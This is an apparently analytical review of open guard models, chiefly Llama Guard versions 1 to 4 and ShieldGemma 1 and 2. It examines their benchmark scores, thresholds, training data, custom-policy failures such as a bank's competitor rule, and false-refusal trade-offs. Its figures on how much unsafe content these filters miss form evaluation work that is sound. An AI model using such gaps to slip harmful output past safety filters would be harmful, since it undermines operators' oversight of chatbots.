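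Llama Guard's 0.626 on ToxicChat was the best score of the three tools, but it was well below its score on OpenAI's set, partly because ToxicChat has a much lower share of unsafe texts. Inan and colleagues say they put ToxicChat's taxonomy into the prompt with a brief description, but they don't print the wording. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Replicating AUPRC of 0.624 in ToxiChat*, jaimebellver asked which prompt and settings would reproduce the result. Two other users replied that they were stuck too, and nobody from Meta answered.

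Later runs scored higher. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) got 0.635 in *GradSafe*, and Hu and colleagues got 0.701 with the default instructions. If the runs were comparable, Llama Guard did better on ToxicChat with its own six categories than with a description of ToxicChat's policy. However, the teams could have used different releases of the dataset or different settings. These results show no sign that the adapted prompt helped.

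The AUPRC also does not show how many toxic prompts an operator would miss. At Llama Guard's default threshold, Xie and colleagues measured a precision of 0.744 and a recall of 0.396, which means it missed about 60% of the toxic prompts. Hu and colleagues found that if false alarms were limited to one in a thousand harmless prompts, Llama Guard would catch 5% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat and 15% of the unsafe texts in OpenAI's set.

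Guard models have improved a good deal since 2023. Bassani and Sanchez measured an F1 of 0.744 for Llama Guard on OpenAI's set and 0.561 on ToxicChat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.829 and 0.799 on the same sets for the 20b model.

### Fine-tuning, and a control that scored zero

In the last experiment, Inan and colleagues adapted Llama Guard by fine-tuning it instead of relying on the prompt alone. They used 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data, and did the same with Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard's base model. Llama Guard performed about as well with 20% of the data as Llama 2 did with all of it, and better than Llama 2 when both had the same amount.

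The training half of ToxicChat has about 5,100 prompts, so 20% is roughly 1,000 prompts, of which fewer than 80 are toxic. That saves money for an operator who pays for labels. But Llama Guard had already trained on about 10,500 examples from Meta, so its total was more than twice that of Llama 2. The result shows that a model that has learned one safety policy needs fewer new examples to learn a related one. It doesn't show that the written policy in the prompt contributed, because an ordinary classifier with fixed categories might benefit similarly from earlier training.

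The experiment also compared the two models before any fine-tuning on ToxicChat. Llama Guard scored 0.626. Llama 2 produced malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe", so the team had no measured score for it and entered zero "for the sake of completeness", which is lower than random ranking would have scored.

Other researchers did get usable answers out of Llama 2. Xie and colleagues asked the chat version for a one-word safety assessment, without giving it a list of categories. It reached an F1 of 0.373 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.517 for Llama Guard. It caught 82% of the toxic prompts but flagged far too many harmless ones. Hu and colleagues instead gave Llama 2 the user's prompt and took the score it assigned to "Cannot" as the first token of its reply, reasoning that a model close to refusing has probably received a harmful request. This score gave an AUPRC of 0.540, compared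 with 0.701 for Llama Guard in the same study.

So the gap between Llama Guard and its base model is probably much smaller than the paper's 0.626 against zero. But Xie and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and Hu and colleagues' method also depends on refusals. Inan and colleagues write only "Llama2-7b", which may mean the version without that training. That version is worse at following instructions, which would explain the malformed output. A fairer control would have been the chat version with the same written policy in its prompt, which researchers later tried with stronger base models.

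Xie and colleagues also offer some evidence that part of the head start in fine-tuning was available without Meta's labelled data. They pair each user prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculate how training on that pair would change the chat model's parameters. Unsafe prompts produce similar patterns of change, which a simple classifier can learn to recognise. With 20% of ToxicChat's training data, this classifier did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it.

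### Which kinds of unseen category the tests covered

These tests mostly covered categories that Llama Guard had already been trained on under other names. Hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, for example, make up most of OpenAI's taxonomy. OpenAI's policy and Llama Guard's also share many exceptions, such as allowing sexual health information. A model that detects harmful content well in general should therefore do well on these tests whether or not it uses the new policy text.

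The tests included only some content on which the taxonomies draw the line differently, mainly graphic violence. In principle, OpenAI's set could also test the opposite case, where content is unsafe only under Meta's policy, such as a request for help buying cannabis. OpenAI's taxonomy has no category for drugs, guns or most other crimes. Inan and colleagues don't report how many such texts the set contains or how Llama Guard labelled them, and the overall score doesn't separate them from the rest.

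Harassment and jailbreaks are the harms most likely to be new to Llama Guard. Harassment has its own one-vs-all score, but jailbreaks don't, because ToxicChat groups them with other harms under a single label. Many jailbreaks also request content that Llama Guard was trained to flag, such as erotica, so it could catch them without detecting the jailbreak itself.

None of the tests included a domain rule, a serious omission for a model whose makers invited users to write their own categories. In May 2024 a Meta developer acknowledged in *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs* that even the next version could generalise poorly to categories far from ordinary content moderation.

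Inan and colleagues also never removed a category from training and then tested the model on it. They could have left every drug-related example out of the fine-tuning data, trained on the other five categories, and then tested the model on drugs with that guideline in the prompt. This would have taken little compute, since training took only 500 steps on one machine. Drugs would have been a good choice because Llama Guard scored 0.944 on them after training on several hundred examples, while OpenAI's API, which had no such category, scored 0.085. Comparing the retrained model's score with those two would have given a fairly direct measure of how well Llama Guard can classify a category from a written guideline alone.

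## Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4: more categories, and a custom rule that failed

Meta released Llama Guard 2 in April 2024, Llama Guard 3 in July 2024 and Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. To cover harms missing from the first version, Meta mostly added categories and collected training examples for them. It also kept telling operators that they could write their own categories. In May 2024, a user posted a custom rule against discussing a bank's competitors that didn't work, and a Meta developer tried to fix it.

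| Version | Base model | Categories | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B | 6 | Text |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Text in eight languages |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 13 | Text with one image |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | 14 | Text with several images |

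### The MLCommons taxonomy

Llama Guard 2 replaced Meta's six categories with 11 of the 13 hazards in a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Meta's model card (Llama Team, 2024), which another Hugging Face account hosts as *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, lists these as violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content.

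Some of these categories cover harms that the first version listed under other headings. Guns and drugs, which used to have their own categories, became examples of non-violent crime, alongside theft, fraud and hacking. Specialised advice (financial, medical or legal), privacy and intellectual property had no counterpart in the first version.

The prompt template in Meta's *Llama Guard 2* keeps only the "should not" part of each guideline, so it no longer includes the exceptions for sexual health advice and factual information about drugs. Meta's documents are also inconsistent in places. For example, the model card lists creating or using regulated substances as drug crimes, while the template lists creating or trafficking narcotics. A question about how long to wait between two doses of MDMA arguably violates the model card's wording but not the template's.

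Operators can even leave the guidelines out. The template first lists the categories as bare headings, such as "Non-Violent Crimes", and offers the full descriptions as an addition. With only the headings, the model relies on what it learned in training about what each category covers. Much of the policy is therefore learned in training, and an operator who writes a different guideline under a familiar heading is working against that training.

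The two hazards that the Llama Team left out of version 2 were elections and defamation. Judging them requires current facts, so the team recommended pairing the model with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Version 3 included both categories three months later. Meta collected more human and synthetic data for them, according to its *Llama-Guard-3-8B* page, but warns there that they may still need up-to-date knowledge. The election office from the earlier example would now find a ready-made category for false information about voting, but the model still can't recognise a wrong polling date unless the right one is in its training data or the prompt.

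Version 3 also has a category that isn't on the MLCommons list, Code Interpreter Abuse, for chatbots that can run code. It covers attempts to overload the machine or break out of the isolated environment where the code runs. The variants described in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* and *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* don't include this category.

### Version 4 and Meta's support since then

Llama Guard 4 added no categories. Its main new feature is the ability to judge prompts that contain several images. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a model whose layers each contain one shared block that processes every token and sixteen that each process only some. Meta deleted the sixteen and fine-tuned the remaining model on data from the two larger Llama Guard 3 models, plus new multilingual and multi-image examples. The model card, copied in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, reports a recall of 69%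 on English replies, 4 percentage points above version 3, and a false positive rate (the share of safe texts that the model flags) of 11%.

Version 3's recall is 65% in those figures, although Meta had reported 93% for the same model in 2024. Both numbers are for English replies under the MLCommons taxonomy. The newer one averages 13 categories with equal weight and probably comes from a harder set of texts. Meta hasn't published either test set. An operator can't compare scores from different cards, even for the same model.

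Meta does not seem to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4. In August 2026, the developer site menu on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page listed Llama Guard 4 but no later version. By then Meta had moved on from the Llama line, releasing an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer on August 10, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In the Llama 4 model card, quoted by ConductAtlas, Meta had told developers to deploy protections like Llama Guard. The card in meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* recommends "additional guardrails" without naming any, and the release doesn't include a guard model. At least one hosting company has dropped Llama Guard 4. LLM Gateway's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page lists the Groq-hosted version as deactivated since March 29, 2026. Operators can still download the model and run it themselves.

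### Training on policies that flip the label

Llama Guard 2 fixed one gap in the first version's training, which had never included an edited policy. The Llama Team took existing training examples and asked Llama 2 70B to write a new policy that would reverse each example's label, for example by permitting a text that the original policy made unsafe. They then trained the guard model on the text with the new policy and the flipped label.

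Unlike dropping categories, flipping can also produce rules against harmless text, such as the furniture shop's ban on talk of competitors. It also makes the model use the guideline's text, at least when the heading stays the same and only the text under it changes. The Llama Team don't report how many flipped examples they used, how often they flipped in each direction, or how the model performed without these examples. Meta's descriptions of the training data for versions 3 and 4 don't mention the technique, so it isn't clear whether Meta kept using it.

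The evidence that it worked comes from three public datasets. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, along with unsafe ones. OpenAI Moderation is the set that Meta had used for the first version. BeaverTails has questions with answers, and its policy counts more texts as unsafe than Llama Guard 2's does. The scores are F1:

| | XSTest | OpenAI Moderation | BeaverTails |
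|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.884 | 0.807 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4 | 0.895 | 0.842 | 0.802 |
| Llama Guard 2, fine-tuned on BeaverTails | – | – | 0.852 |

The first Llama Guard's results on XSTest and OpenAI Moderation are identical, including the false positive rate, so one of them may be a copying error. Bassani and Sanchez got a similar score on OpenAI's set, which suggests that the XSTest figure is wrong. GPT-4 had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 2 on all three sets, but it flagged 9% to 26% of the safe texts, compared with 6% to 8% for Llama Guard 2.

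The Llama Team conclude that Llama Guard 2 adapts well to other policies. But the model card doesn't state which policy was in the prompt for these runs. The improvement could come from the flipped examples, a better base model, or the extra training data on ordinary harms, and a single comparison between versions isn't enough to tell which.

BeaverTails is the most informative of the three because it differs from Meta's policy mainly in where it draws a boundary. Fine-tuning on its labelled data raised Llama Guard 2's F1 from 0.736 to 0.852, but also raised the false positive rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Much of the mismatch therefore remained until the model was trained on examples, which is why the team advises operators with custom policies to fine-tune.

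Meta is also cautious about comparing guard models. In the cards for versions 2 and 3, it warns that each model should do better on data whose policy matches its own, and it calls for an industry standard. The card for version 4 leaves out competitors for this reason, although outsiders such as the Qwen team have since made the comparison. The warning is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice that operators can customise the categories. If a guard model reliably followed whatever policy was in its prompt, one could give every model the test set's policy and compare them fairly.

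### How much an added category helped

When Meta expanded the taxonomy, it tested each older version on the new categories. These comparisons are closer to a test on new harms than anything in the first Llama Guard paper.

On the test set for version 2's 11 categories, the first Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.665, compared with 0.915 for version 2. The Llama Team attribute its low score to the categories it was never trained on. But its AUPRC was 0.854, and it flagged only 2.7% of the safe texts. It probably ranked many of the unsafe texts above the safe ones but gave them scores below the threshold of 0.5. An operator who had used it for the larger taxonomy without lowering the threshold would have missed many unsafe texts.

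Code Interpreter Abuse produced the opposite error. Meta ran version 2, which had no such category, on a test set for it:

| | F1 | AUPRC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.670 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.885 | 0.967 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.636 | – | 0.90 |

Llama Guard 2 flagged two thirds of the safe texts. GPT-4's scores imply that at least 44% of the texts were unsafe, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of at least 0.61, not far below version 2's result. Meta had deliberately written safe examples close to the boundary, and version 2 had been trained to classify hacking as a crime. It may well have flagged most requests that looked like hacking without distinguishing those that abused the interpreter.

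Version 3, trained on examples of the category, cut the false positive rate to 12.5%. Part of that drop may come from version 3's newer base model, and Meta doesn't report whether it put the new guideline in version 2's prompt. Still, the drop is large enough to show why Meta would add training data rather than rely on the prompt.

Training on a category didn't always make the model reliable on it. In Meta's own tests on replies, Llama Guard 2 missed 4% of the texts on violent crimes but 28% of those on self-harm. Meta counted a text as caught even if the model gave the wrong category. Self-harm had been the smallest category in the first version's training data.

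### What version 3 blocked, and what it blocked by mistake

Meta also measured how well Llama Guard 3 works as a filter around the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters. A violation is an unsafe reply that reaches the user, and a false refusal is a harmless request that gets no answer. Relative to the chatbot without a filter, the changes in English were:

| What the guard model checked | Violations | False refusals |
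|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% |
| Replies only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

If the chatbot alone had produced 100 violations and 100 false refusals, checking both questions and replies would leave 14 violations but raise false refusals to 202. Checking only the replies prevents nearly as many violations with about a quarter as many extra false refusals, probably because the chatbot can still answer a worrying question safely. Filtering was less effective in other languages. With both checks, the reduction in violations ranged from 48% in Italian to 77% in German, and the average over all of Meta's benchmarks was 65%.

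The reductions also varied by category. With both checks, they were:

| Category | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|
| Defamation, elections, intellectual property, non-violent crimes, sexual content | 100% |
| Hate | 91% |
| Sex-related crimes | 88% |
| Violent crimes | 80% |
| Specialised advice | 70% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 62% |
| Privacy | 60% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 59% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0% |

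These percentages probably rest on very few violations. For hate, the three set-ups gave reductions of 36%, 82% and 91%, which match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11 after rounding. The figures for child sexual exploitation also fit counts out of 17. The zero for indiscriminate weapons could mean that the filter caught nothing or that the chatbot had produced no violations to catch.

Meta presents these figures as a guide to which categories a developer should switch on or off. However, it reports false refusals only for all categories combined, so a developer can see what each category prevents but not how many harmless requests it blocks. The figures also cover only categories that Meta trained the model on.

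### A bank that banned talk of its competitors

In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, the user celmore25 describes giving the model a policy with two categories, one against political topics and one against engaging with financial institutions that compete with JP Morgan. In the test conversation, a customer asks about savings account rates, the chatbot quotes one, and the customer then asks about doing the same with Goldman Sachs. Llama Guard 2 kept labeling this last message "safe", though celmore25 expected "unsafe". It wasn't clear whether the prompt or the model was at fault.

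A Meta developer replied that the synthetic training data had helped on content moderation datasets, but that generalisation to categories as unusual as these "could still be limited". The developer also pointed to a similar complaint about the first Llama Guard, and suggested four remedies:

- fine-tune the model on the custom taxonomy, with synthetic data if necessary
- write more informative guidelines and choose a different threshold
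- add retrieval for rules that depend on current facts
- use chain-of-thought, which means having a model reason in words before it gives a verdict

The developer tried two of these on the Goldman Sachs message. With the original policy, the probability of "unsafe" was 0.020. It rose to 0.148 when the developer expanded the guideline to forbid mentioning competitors as well as engaging with them, and listed Goldman Sachs among the examples. To illustrate chain-of-thought, the developer added a note after the conversation stating that Goldman Sachs competes with JP Morgan and that the conversation therefore engages with a competitor. With this note, the probability was 0.202. It is unclear from the post whether this last prompt contained the original guideline or the expanded one.

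The first verdict is partly defensible, because a customer who asks about Goldman Sachs isn't obviously "engaging with" it, and the original guideline didn't name any competitors. Neither reason applies to the expanded guideline, which names the bank and forbids mentioning it.

The model did respond to the text, since the few lines added to the guideline cut the odds in favour of "safe" from 49 to 1 to about 6 to 1. But even when a note in the prompt contained the answer, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of "safe". The model then had all the information it needed, so a more likely explanation is that its training had taught it to treat polite questions about savings accounts as safe, and the new rule wasn't enough to overcome that.

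The note is also impractical. Llama Guard 2 outputs its verdict first, so the developer had to write the reasoning by hand. In a real system, another model would have to write the note for every message. If that model could correctly write "thus, the conversation engages with" a competitor, it would already have classified the conversation, and the operator wouldn't need the guard model.

One conversation can't establish how often such rules fail, but the exchange is useful because the scores show how far the model was from the right answer, which the label "safe" alone would not show. Researchers at Bloomberg later tested Llama Guard 3 on financial policies with many more messages.

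### What a lower threshold would cost

The operator could keep the model and lower the threshold. These are the results for the Goldman Sachs message at four settings:

| What the prompt contained | Score | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guideline | 0.020 | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Guideline that names competitors | 0.148 | missed | missed | caught | caught |
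| Note that states the violation | 0.202 | missed | caught | caught | caught |

With the expanded guideline, a threshold of 0.1 is enough. The developer didn't report how the bank's harmless messages score under the same policy, so we can't tell whether using that threshold is a good idea. It would work well if harmless messages score around 0.001, as questions about opening hours might, but it would be useless if ordinary questions about interest rates score 0.15, because it would flag those too.

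Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 mention a competitor, and that all 100 score 0.148. A threshold of 0.5 catches none of them and a threshold of 0.1 catches all of them. The number of false alarms depends on the share of the other 9,900 messages that score above 0.1:

| Harmless messages above 0.1 | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.50 |
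| 4% | 396 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 990 | 0.09 |

On Meta's test set, Llama Guard 2 flagged 4% of the safe texts at a threshold of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.1 would flag at least as many. A bank's traffic under a two-rule policy is probably easier to classify than Meta's test set, which includes many texts about crime and sex. If version 2's scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, as Liu and colleagues found for the first version, most harmless messages would score well below 0.1. The bank might therefore be closer to the first row than the third, but it would need to test a few hundred of its own messages, labelled under its own rule, to find out.

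The threshold also applies to every category in the prompt. Suppose the bank adds its competitor rule to Meta's 11 categories and lowers the threshold to 0.1 for that rule. It then also flags every message that scores at least 0.1 for violence or specialised financial advice, which a bank's customers often ask for. The bank can avoid this by giving the competitor rule its own prompt and threshold, but this requires running the model twice on each message. For this rule, a search for competitors' names would have caught the message about Goldman Sachs with less computation.

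## ShieldGemma: one policy per question, at three sizes

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024 in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each is fine-tuned from Gemma 2, a general language model. Llama Guard takes a list of categories at once, whereas ShieldGemma takes a single guideline and answers "Yes" if the text violates it and "No" if it doesn't. Checking a message against four guidelines therefore takes four runs, but each guideline gets its own score and can have its own threshold.

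### From "Yes" or "No" to a score

The prompt in *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) opens by casting the model as a policy expert, then gives the user's message, one guideline and a question about whether the message violates that guideline. When the model classifies a chatbot's reply, the prompt also includes that reply, and the guideline describes what the chatbot may not generate. The prompt ends with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" and then reason step by step. The reasoning can't improve the verdict because it comes afterwards, and Google advises operators to use only the score.

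The score comes from the probabilities of the two words:

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. $T$ is the temperature and $\alpha$ is a smoothing term. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words:

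| $T$ | $\alpha$ | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.775 / (0.775 + 0.447) | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) | 0.70 |

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The smoothing term does too, but its effect is strongest when the model gives little probability to either word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.003 and "No" has 0.001, the score is 0.75 without smoothing, but about 0.50 with an $\alpha$ of 0.1. Smoothing is useful if an unusual guideline leads the model to put most of its probability on some other first word.

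Neither $T$ nor $\alpha$ can move a score across 0.5, so neither changes verdicts at that threshold. Zeng and colleagues set $T$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0 in their evaluation, which makes the formula the same as Llama Guard's, with "Yes" and "No" in place of "unsafe" and "safe".

### Taking the highest score

To classify a message as safe or unsafe overall, Zeng and colleagues take its highest score across all the guidelines. A message that scores 0.05 for sexual content, 0.20 for hate speech, 0.40 for dangerous content and 0.70 for harassment has an overall score of 0.70.

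Adding a guideline can raise this overall score but never lower it, so false alarms accumulate. If each of six guidelines wrongly flags 2% of safe messages, the combination flags between 2% and 12% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. One custom rule the model misunderstands could make the whole filter unusable. The operator can avoid this by keeping the scores separate.

The wording of the guideline also matters, because ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive to the specific user-provided description of safety principles", according to Google's *Model Page*. Google's own documents word the guidelines inconsistently. The training template in the paper has a short hate speech guideline that lists eight characteristics, such as race and religion. The version on the model page adds others, including age and veteran status, and explicitly allows positive references to protected groups.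 An operator who copies either version can't be sure it matches the text used in training.

### How Google made the training data

Zeng and colleagues generated most of their examples with language models. They limited these to English and four harms: hate speech, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment. Gemini, Google's general model, listed risky topics and sub-topics, and things people ask chatbots to write, such as emails and tweets. A language model then wrote prompts from combinations of these. For example, it turned "chef", "stereotype", "report" and "hate speech" into a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are.

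That request probably isn't hate speech under Google's guideline, which doesn't protect people based on their profession. The team expected such cases and left the labels to human raters.

| Stage | Texts |
|---|---|
| Generated prompts | 50,000 |
| Generated prompts with replies | 50,000 |
| Harder and more varied examples | 20,000 |
| Anthropic's crowdworker conversations | 14,000 |
| Total before selection | 134,000 |
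| Selected for human labelling | 15,000 |
| Used for training | 10,500 |
| Used for testing | 4,500 |

One model reviewed batches of existing texts and suggested improvements, and another followed those suggestions to write the harder and more varied examples. The Anthropic conversations come from the same research project that Fedorov and colleagues name as the source of Llama Guard's prompts.

To select texts, the team then used an earlier Gemma model to estimate the probability that each one violated any of the guidelines. They favoured texts with estimates close to 0.5, which are the most uncertain. They also grouped similar texts and drew from each group in turn to limit near-duplicates. They kept 10% of the texts with estimates near 0 or 1, in case those estimates were wrong.

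Three people rated each selected text, and the majority decided its label. The team then expanded the training data by having a language model swap identity terms, for example replacing a mention of Japanese people with another ethnic group. People removed the bad rewrites, and the rest kept the original label.

The swaps should make the model treat groups more equally, but they could also make some custom policies harder to follow. For example, Chakrabarti and colleagues' narrow hate speech policy forbids only threats against a few groups, so changing the group can change the correct label. The swaps train ShieldGemma to keep the label the same.

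Zeng and colleagues trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 examples to match the size of Llama Guard's training set. This makes the comparison between the two fairer, though ShieldGemma has a newer base model and they selected its examples to be informative.

### What the model learns about guidelines

ShieldGemma has six guidelines, covering the four targeted harms, violence, and obscenity and profanity. Zeng and colleagues don't specify how they paired texts with guidelines. They trained on 64,000 prompts (4,000 steps of 16 prompts each), close to the 63,000 they would get by pairing each of the 10,500 texts with all six guidelines. If they paired them this way, a racist joke would have the target "Yes" under hate speech and "No" under sexual content, so the model would have to use the guideline to get both right.

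As with Llama Guard, though, the model would only need to recognise which of six familiar guidelines is in the prompt. The paper describes no reworded guidelines and no flipped labels like those Meta used for Llama Guard 2.

A comparison with GPT-4 suggests that ShieldGemma also learned distinctions that aren't in the guidelines. GPT-4 classified 76% of the hate speech texts as harassment too, and the scoring counted most of these as errors. But the harassment guideline prohibits abusive content aimed at another person, and much hate speech arguably fits that description. ShieldGemma separated the two better, presumably because it had trained on the raters' labels. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this training gives it an advantage over GPT-4. ShieldGemma wouldn't have that advantage with an operator's new guideline, which comes without labels.

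The paper reports scores by category only for the four harms its pipeline targeted. It gives no separate scores for violence and obscenity, which could have served as a small test of categories with little training data. The test set contains 70 violent texts and 40 obscene ones, and if the team split the data randomly, the training set had roughly 160 and 90.

### Did the larger models do better?

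These are the AUPRC scores for the three sizes:

| | Google's prompts | Google's replies | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.887 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.894 | 0.817 | 0.907 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.886 | 0.811 |
| Llama Guard 7B | – | – | 0.847 | 0.626 |

All three sizes beat Llama Guard on both public datasets, but the differences between the sizes are small. Zeng and colleagues report that, averaged over the two datasets, the 9B and 27B models score 1.2% and 1.7% higher than the 2B model. These are differences in AUPRC of about 0.012 and 0.017.

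The gains behind these averages are inconsistent. Compared with the 2B model, the 9B model gained 0.020 on OpenAI's set and only 0.004 on ToxicChat, while the 27B model gained 0.033 on ToxicChat and lost 0.001 on OpenAI's set. Even the 9B model's gain on OpenAI's set could be mostly noise, since the standard error there is around 0.016. It's hard to see a clear benefit from making the model more than 13 times larger.

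Zeng and colleagues nevertheless write that their larger models do better on benchmarks with "new harm types and text styles", though they add that this needs more experiments. Their results support the claim about text styles better than the one about harm types.

On ToxicChat, the team used ShieldGemma's own six guidelines. The 27B model had its largest gain in the comparison there, but this is not evidence that it follows new guidelines better. The gain may reflect better handling of unfamiliar text, since real users' messages differ from Google's generated prompts. None of the six guidelines covers ToxicChat's jailbreaks, but the jailbreaks again have no separate score.

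OpenAI's set is a better test of new categories because the team used OpenAI's own definitions. They gave the model one definition per query and took the highest score. The 27B model did no better than the 2B model on this set. There is no run with ShieldGemma's own guidelines for comparison, so we can't tell how much OpenAI's definitions contributed. For Llama Guard, switching to OpenAI's categories added only 0.010.

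Most of OpenAI's categories also resemble ShieldGemma's. Zeng and colleagues single out only self-harm as a category they don't directly predict. But their guideline on dangerous content already covers content "harming oneself and/or others" and lists instructions for suicide as an example, so a request for suicide methods violates both that guideline and OpenAI's self-harm policy. For ShieldGemma, self-harm is therefore mostly a familiar part of a broader category, and good results on it would be little evidence of how well the model handles a genuinely new harm, such as false voting information.

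### Later tests of size and new categories

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, found a much larger gap between the two smaller models. They generated safe and unsafe texts from more than 150 published policies in eight domains, and scored each guard model's verdicts. A selection of the F1 scores:

| Domain | ShieldGemma 2B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, messaging | 0.048 | 0.387 |
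| Education | 0.022 | 0.182 |
| Code generation | 0.165 | 0.253 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.268 | 0.513 |
| Finance | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| Law | 0.000 | 0.028 |

The 9B model clearly does better, but both models perform poorly. Half of the texts are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67. The near-zero scores in finance and law should be interpreted carefully, because "No" would be the correct answer for insider trading if the prompt contained only Google's guidelines. Researchers at Bloomberg later tested ShieldGemma directly on financial policies.

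Thresholds could partly explain the difference from Google's results. Zeng and colleagues report AUPRC and "optimal F1", the F1 at whichever threshold works best on the test data. The 2B model may rank texts almost as well as the 9B model but give most unsafe texts a score below 0.5.

Larger models don't always give more accurate verdicts either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports an accuracy of 62.4% for the 2B model and 54.7% for the 9B model. *UniGuard* (2026), which fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3Guard, found only marginal gains from size on input formats absent from training, and attributes more of the improvement to the structure of the training data.

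The best evidence that ShieldGemma can handle new categories comes from another company's test. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) present a 3B guard model that, like ShieldGemma, answers one yes-or-no question at a time. To compare it with other models, they wrote a taxonomy of 52 categories, each with a close neighbour, such as hacking and malware. A question about hacking is asked of texts about both hacking and malware, and the correct answer for the malware texts is "no".

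Recognizing harm in general isn't enough here, since the texts that don't match the question are harmful too. In the validation set, about 62% of the texts matched the question, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 0.77. If the test set has a similar mix, ShieldGemma 9B did far better than that on cybercrime, which none of its guidelines mentions. It scored 0.93 or higher on hacking, malware and account takeover, at a threshold of 0.5. It also did well on most kinds of property crime. It scored below 0.60 on a few categories, including some about sexual content, which it was trained on.

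This suggests that ShieldGemma kept much of Gemma 2's ability to tell subjects apart. However, Calvi and colleagues didn't test Gemma 2 itself, so fine-tuning may not have improved that ability, or may even have reduced it. The test also doesn't cover moved boundaries or domain rules. Recognising that a text is about malware is easier than deciding whether a particular company's policy permits it.

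### ShieldGemma 2: the same question about images

*ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to images. It has 4 billion parameters and is built on the newer Gemma 3. Its three default guidelines cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. Gemini, rather than human raters, labeled the training images. For half of the training data, the model had to give a short reason with its verdict.

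The prompt includes an instruction to follow the exact wording of the guideline and not to interpret beyond it. Operators can add their own guidelines or replace the default ones using the "custom_policies" setting, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues at Google didn't test custom policies on a harm outside the three guidelines. For their external test they used UnsafeBench, which has 11 categories of unsafe image, but they kept only the images closest to their own categories and relabelled them under their own guidelines, which left 603 images. Relabelling tests the default policy fairly, but it removes the disagreements between policies that a test of customisation would need. They write that the model can generalise to custom policies, but acknowledge that they didn't fine-tune it for any beyond the three.

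Fine-tuning Gemma 3 into ShieldGemma 2 raised its F1 on the developers' own test images from 0.825 to 0.886 for sexual content, from 0.842 to 0.937 for dangerous content and from 0.801 to 0.850 for violence. Gemma 3 could therefore already apply these guidelines fairly well without safety fine-tuning. It is still unknown whether the fine-tuning would help or hurt on a guideline it didn't cover.

The default guidelines miss a lot of what people consider harmful. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators in the Global South, ShieldGemma 2 classified as safe 55.5% of the images that participants marked as harmful.

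Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, tested ShieldGemma 2 with a custom policy. Their images are harmful for what people can do with them, such as forged documents, fake app screens and posters with dangerous medical advice. They wrote a policy with ten categories, including financial fraud, forged credentials and disinformation, and gave the same text to four models. The test had 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same types:

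| Model | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 0% |

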